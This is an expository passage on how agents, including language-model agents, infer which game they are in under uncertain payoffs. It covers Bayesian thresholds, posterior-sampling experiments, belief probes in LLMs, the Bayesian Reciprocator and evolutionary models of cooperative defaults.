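The 82 per cent threshold corresponds to odds of 4.5 to 1. Three payoffs of exactly 4 multiply the odds by e^1.5, or 4.48, which brings the agent almost exactly to the threshold, so it needs about three observations when there is no noise. With noise, three observations are enough only about half the time when the game is a stag hunt, and the agent wrongly passes the threshold about 4 per cent of the time when it is a prisoner's dilemma. The agent needs about twelve observations for a 90 per cent chance of passing the threshold in a stag hunt.

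The agent sees these payoffs only if it cooperates, but until it passes the threshold, its best choice for the current round is to defect. At even odds, cooperating lowers its average payoff by 0.7 per round.

The agent would also learn more by defecting, because a player who defects on a cooperator gets 3 in the stag hunt and 5 in the prisoner's dilemma, a gap of 2 instead of 1. A single payoff of exactly 3 would raise the chance that the game is a stag hunt from 50 to 88 per cent. If the partner never reacted, the agent should therefore defect once or twice to learn which game it is in and then settle on a strategy, but most partners do react.

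### The payoff that cooperation never reveals

In some pairs of games, mutual cooperation doesn't reveal which game the agent is in. With R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the game is a stag hunt if T is 2 and a prisoner's dilemma if T is 5. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 in both, so even a thousand rounds of it would not make either game more likely. The agent can learn T only by defecting while its partner cooperates, which looks like betrayal to the partner.

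If an agent defects once to test which game it is in, a tit-for-tat partner retaliates in the next round. The agent gets T and then 0, when two rounds of cooperation would have given it 6. It therefore loses 4 if the game is the stag hunt and 1 if it is the prisoner's dilemma. If the partner never forgives, the agent loses all future cooperation.

The agent may not need to know which game it is in. Cooperating with a partner who reciprocates is right in the stag hunt, and also in the prisoner's dilemma if the two are likely enough to meet again. Not knowing T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, becomes a problem in the last round, when the partner turns out to cooperate whatever happens, or when the agent cooperates out of habit with a stranger it will meet only once. This is one way an agent with a good record in one setting can be badly prepared for another.

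Some tests carry less risk. The agent can read the rules, watch other players, or learn from what follows an accidental defection. It can also defect in an announced final round, when retaliation is impossible, though what it learns will help only in later games. Announcing that a defection is a test is less useful, since an exploiter would say the same.

### An experiment with unknown payoffs

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, March 2026) tested whether language models could keep to a cooperative plan without seeing the payoff table. Copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played each other, and each agent saw every action but only its own payoffs, with noise added.

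Kang's method, posterior-sampling best response, has three steps:

1. From a menu, pick one strategy that the other player might be following, with better-supported strategies more likely to come up.
2. Pick one possible payoff table in the same way.
3. Simulate several plans against that strategy and table, and follow the plan that earns the most.

Sampling differs from the threshold rule. In the example with the 80 per cent partner, an agent that thinks the stag hunt is 60 per cent likely should defect. An agent that samples would act as if it were in the stag hunt 60 per cent of the time, and so would often cooperate too early. Kang proves that when payoffs are known and scaled from 0 to 1, the expected loss from sampling the other player's strategy is at most the chance that two independent draws from the agent's belief would differ. That limit is 0.48 when the belief is split 60 to 40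 between two strategies and 0.095 when it is split 95 to 5, so the maximum expected loss shrinks as evidence builds up.

Kang compared this method with asking the model directly for an action and with asking it to predict the other player's move before acting. The games were battle of the sexes, the prisoner's dilemma and three business-like games. In "Promo", two sellers take turns running a promotion. In "Samaritan", a helper wants a recipient to work, but the recipient prefers to be idle. In "Lemons", a seller chooses the quality of a product while a buyer decides whether to buy it.

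The table shows how often play followed the target cooperative path in rounds 190 to 200, averaged over 20 runs.

| Game | Direct answer | Predict, then act | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| Promo | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
| Samaritan | 5.0% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
| Lemons | 10.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

When the agents could see the payoffs, posterior sampling scored at least 99.5 per cent in every game and the other methods scored zero.

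In the prisoner's dilemma, all three methods always ended in either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so the low scores of the agents that answered directly came from settling on mutual defection rather than from chaotic play. They got 0 points a round when they could have had 3. The Samaritan result is useful because unconditional kindness fails in that game. If the helper always helps, the recipient does best in each round by not working, so the target path depends on the helper's threat to stop.

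But the posterior-sampling agents were given candidate payoff tables that made the inference easier. The tables contained nine possible values for each outcome, from two standard deviations of the noise below the true value to two above it, with the true value always in the middle. Kang's prisoner's dilemma had T = 5, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −5, so if the noise had a standard deviation below 0.5, every candidate table was still a prisoner's dilemma. In that case the agent already knew which game it was in and only had to estimate the size of its payoffs.

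The prompt also described the target strategy and told agents to expect the other player to follow it, so none of them had to discover the cooperative plan. Because all three methods had this advantage, it can't explain the gap between them. Kang also switched off the model's usual reasoning for the direct answers, so the comparison doesn't show how well the model would have done with reasoning left on.

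Kang's mathematical guarantee doesn't solve the problem of the unseen payoff. When payoffs are unknown, it rests on the assumption that the agent ends up believing only in payoff tables that give the right value to every plan it could follow. Some of those plans begin with a defection, and an agent that always cooperates gets no evidence about what they would earn. The guarantee also doesn't cover games such as matching pennies, in which no pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium.

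A harder version would include tables from several games in the menu, not name a target, and pair the agent with partners other than a copy of itself.

### From observation to belief to action

An agent can fail to adapt to a game because it misread the evidence, drew the wrong conclusion, or reached the right conclusion and then ignored it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, published in May 2026, tried to separate these failures in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated two-action games, a version of poker, and a word game in which one player secretly lacks information that the others share.

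Each game had a hidden fact, such as how likely an opponent was to choose each action or which card the opponent held. The researchers prompted the model to identify this fact. They also trained a probe, a simple formula for predicting the fact from the model's activations. The probe was more accurate than the model's own answer in four of five comparisons. A model's activations may therefore contain useful information about which game it is in, even when the model can't identify the game in its answer.

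That information became less accurate when the model had to combine several steps of inference, and it reflected the first and latest observations too strongly. In the three-payoff example above, an agent that noticed only the first and last payoffs would put the chance of a stag hunt at 88 per cent instead of 83. Over long interactions, the models' updates also drifted from Bayes' rule.

The larger problem was that the models used the information poorly. Choosing the best action for the beliefs that the probes recovered would have raised payoffs in about 95 per cent of games. Writing those beliefs into the prompt gave them more influence on the models' choices but did not consistently improve payoffs. In battle of the sexes, GPT-4 similarly failed to act on its own correct predictions.

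Such errors can be basic. In a sample prompt from the study, action B earns the model more points than action A whatever the other player does (9.6 or 7.9, compared with 4.2 or 4.4). The model can therefore pick the better action without predicting the other player's move, yet the prompt's history shows it choosing A in rounds 2 and 8.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the 95 per cent figure should be read with care. To check that the probes weren't doing all the inference, the researchers trained the same kind of formula on the raw facts in the prompt. It did little better than chance at identifying the opponent's type or the game's equilibrium, so the models had done some of the inference. Whether that counts as a belief depends partly on how belief is defined. Testers can't assume that a model will make the right move because it has been told which game it is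 in or has given the right answer.

### Inferring what a partner cares about

An agent that knows every payoff may still not know what its partner wants. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent for this problem, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values its own payoff plus w times the other player's payoff, where w is its current belief that the other player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. It therefore gives the other player's payoff more or less weight as the evidence changes.

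Suppose a player can pay 1 to give another player 3. The agent begins with w at 0.5 and splits the rest of its belief equally between a selfish type and an altruist who values everyone's payoff equally. Giving is worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, so the agent gives. If the partner then gives too, w rises only to about 0.66, because an altruist would also have given. If the partner had kept its money at the start, w would have dropped to about 0.02, assuming that players make mistakes 2.5 per cent of the time, and the agent would have stopped giving.

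A partner who keeps its money after the agent has kept its own may be selfish, or may be a reciprocator responding to what looked like selfishness. To tell which, the agent has to estimate what its partner believes about it, which could lead to an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by having the agent work out what an outsider would conclude from the events both players saw.

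The agent played in a "Game Generator", which produced a new decision every time, with different payoffs and different numbers of players and options. The actions had no names and came in random order, so the agent couldn't succeed by always choosing an action with a particular name or position. In simulated evolution against selfish and altruistic players, it became the most common type when pairs interacted at least three times. In games of nine rounds, it outcompeted selfish players as long as errors occurred less than 30 per cent of the time. It also did well when players met only once but could watch each other's dealings with third parties, unless they misperceived 7.5 per cent or more of what they saw.

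This kind of reciprocity should transfer better than tit-for-tat. If a Bayesian Reciprocator meets a driver in chicken who always goes straight, it should conclude that the driver is selfish, lower w towards zero, and give way because that is better for itself. In a stag hunt, it should hunt hare if its partner always does. These predictions come from the agent's formula, since Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested neither game and only one player at a time chooses in the Game Generator.

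The formula also predicts that the agent will exploit an unconditional altruist once it has identified one, because w falls. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, its opening weight of one half makes it treat the game as chicken, so it would defect on a partner it expected to cooperate. The agent would look selfish against partners with fixed behaviour, so a tester would have to pair it with an agent of its own kind, with which it should cooperate even in the last round.

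Baker's training with uncertain social preferences had a similar aim, but its agents learned to reciprocate from experience. Here the researchers wrote the rule in advance, and the agent can recognise only the types they listed.

### Partners who hide their payoffs

The Bayesian Reciprocator infers how much a partner cares about others from the partner's choices in games whose payoffs are visible. If the partner's payoffs are also hidden, one action can have two explanations. A partner who cooperates might be in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5 and R = 3 but care enough about the agent not to defect, which requires putting a weight above two thirds on the agent's payoff. Or the partner might be selfish but have T = 2, and so have no temptation to defect. More rounds of the same game won't distinguish these explanations. The agent needs to observe the partner in a game where the payoffs are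 public or the stakes have changed. The partner may also be mistaken about the game, since people perceive conflicts differently.

One solution is to ignore the partner's payoffs and predict only its actions. Kang's agents did this, estimating their own payoffs and the other player's strategy. This works as long as the partner keeps the same strategy, but it helps little in a new game, where the same partner may have different incentives.

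An agent can also learn which game it is in from a partner who knows more than it does. Suppose the partner knows whether the game is the stag hunt or the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperates 80 per cent of the time in the first and 20 per cent in the second. If the agent starts at even odds, seeing the partner cooperate once raises its probability of the stag hunt to 80 per cent, nearly as much as three noisy payoffs would. The agent needs a probability of 75 per cent to cooperate with this partner, so one cooperative act is enough.

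A selfish partner could exploit that. In a prisoner's dilemma, the partner could cooperate in the first round while the agent is still defecting, and get 0 instead of 1. The agent, now fairly sure that it is in a stag hunt, cooperates in the second round, and the partner defects and gets 5 instead of 1, for a net gain of 3 points over the two rounds. An agent that allowed for this would give less weight to early cooperation, but would also be slower to trust an honest partner.

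What players say may be even less informative. In the stag hunt, a player who intends to hunt hare gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 2 if the other hunts hare, so it has a reason to promise to hunt stag. In chicken, each driver gains by appearing not to mind a crash.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake their agent's behaviour without adopting it, because the agent's values both cause its actions and identify it to others. This argument is reasonable against a player who pretends to be cooperative and defects straight away, but weaker against a patient one. The selfish type in their model considers only the current decision, while a selfish player who planned ahead could cooperate for as long as that benefited it and defect at the end.

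### Testing strategies without identifying the game

An agent could also try several complete strategies and keep whichever earns the most, without working out the payoff table. An agent that tried only tit-for-tat, steady cooperation and random play could match the benchmark in every game against the stubborn and pattern-spotting partners considered earlier, although no single one of these strategies does so in every game.

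This approach depends on how long each trial lasts and whether the partner changes in response. In chicken, tit-for-tat loses points before it teaches the other driver to give way, so an agent that judged it too early could drop it just before it began to work. A trial of steady defection can also end a good relationship, and strategies tried afterwards will then score badly even if they would have done well before it. When two players run such trials at the same time, each makes the other's results harder to interpret. Ioannou and Romero's simulated pairs did settle on different strategies in different games, so the approach can work, but those pairs learned over a long period with nothing at stake outside the simulation.

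### When a default beats working out the game

Inference takes time and can go wrong, so a fixed habit is sometimes better. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, simulated agents that were unsure whether a prisoner's dilemma would last one round or many. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 3. Each agent saw an imperfect clue, used Bayes' rule to decide which kind of game was more likely, and either played tit-for-tat or defected throughout.

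The first generation almost never cooperated when it believed the game was a single round. Over 10,000 generations, that changed:

| Chance that a "single round" belief is wrong | Average length of repeated games | Chance needed for cooperation to pay | Cooperation that evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 rounds | 12.5% | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 5.6% | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 5.6% | 47% |

The third column applies the rule from the start of this section, assuming a tit-for-tat partner. In a single-round game, cooperating earns 1 less than defecting. In a five-round game, cooperating throughout earns 10 and defecting throughout earns 3, so the gain is 7 and the required chance is 1/(1 + 7). The agents were usually right that they would never meet again, but they still did better on average by cooperating. In the earlier example, the possible loss was larger than the possible gain, so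 the agent had to be 82 per cent sure.

In a second set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they required could evolve. They became very reluctant to conclude that a game would last only one round. With the same costs and benefits, they cooperated in about 60 per cent of single-round games and defected in only 1 per cent of repeated ones.

The size of this effect depends on the agents being unable to change their decision. Suppose an agent defects in the first round against tit-for-tat, then cooperates once it sees that the game is continuing. Over exactly five rounds it earns 3, then −1, then 2 in each of the last three rounds. Its total of 8 is only 2 less than it would earn by cooperating throughout, so opening with cooperation is better only if the chance of a repeated game exceeds one third. At 16 per cent, defecting first would be better.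 With a partner who never forgives, the first defection loses the agent as much as if it could not change its decision. Delton and colleagues tested unforgiving partners, but their agents could not switch to cooperation after defecting.

*Super-additive cooperation* describes how researchers apply the argument to human evolution. If our ancestors lived in small groups and usually met the same people again, selection would have favoured treating a first meeting as the start of a long relationship. That could help explain the generosity towards strangers in Peysakhovich and Rand's experiments, though those experiments can't show where the habit came from.

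*Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) models agents that can give up some of their payoff to work out which game they are in. They face a mixture of prisoner's dilemmas and coordination games. In the main example, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 4, so mutual cooperation earns each player 3. In the coordination games, both players get nothing unless they choose the same action. An agent can follow its default with no loss of payoff, or identify the game and lose an amount that varies at random between 0 and 1.

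An agent that cooperates by default gains from identifying the game only in dilemmas, where defecting saves it 1 unit of payoff. If 60 per cent of games are coordination games, the information is worth at most 0.4 units, so the agent should give up payoff to check the game 40 per cent of the time and cooperate without checking otherwise. It will therefore cooperate in 60 per cent of dilemmas, although it would defect if it recognised them. In this example, selection favours a cooperative default once about 30 per cent of games are coordination games. Below that, it favours agents that always defect and never check.

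Inference is less useful when it is unreliable. An agent loses 3 if it mistakes a coordination game for a dilemma, but saves only 1 if it correctly identifies a dilemma. If its inferences are right 90 per cent of the time, it should stop relying on them once more than 75 per cent of games are coordination games, even if inference uses no resources. If cooperating gave the partner 10 instead of 4, that threshold would fall to 50 per cent.

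For the same reason, an agent can do better by ignoring even clues that take no effort to get. Suppose an instant impression of the game is right 75 per cent of the time and the partner always cooperates. If more than half of all games are coordination games, the agent does better by cooperating even when the game seems to be a dilemma. Bear and colleagues found that selection can favour agents that disregard such clues, so an agent that behaves simply may still be capable of more complicated behaviour.

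Other models support inference more strongly. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Qi and Vul (2022), who found that uncertainty about the game helped agents that reason about other players' attitudes outcompete agents with fixed actions. Researchers also disagree about which default evolution should produce. In Bear and Rand's original model, selection never favoured agents whose first impulse was to defect but who cooperated on reflection. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) traces that result to the assumed spread of deliberation costs and finds that such agents can evolve under other assumptions.

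A default suits the mixture of games that produced it and may not suit another. Suppose an agent can identify which game it is in with 90 per cent accuracy, and has adapted to a world where 80 per cent of games are coordination games. It always cooperates and never checks which game it is in. If it moves to a world where only 10 per cent are coordination games, and its partners still cooperate, checking would be worth about 0.78 a game. But because it no longer checks, it would keep cooperating until something other than its own reasoning changed its habit.
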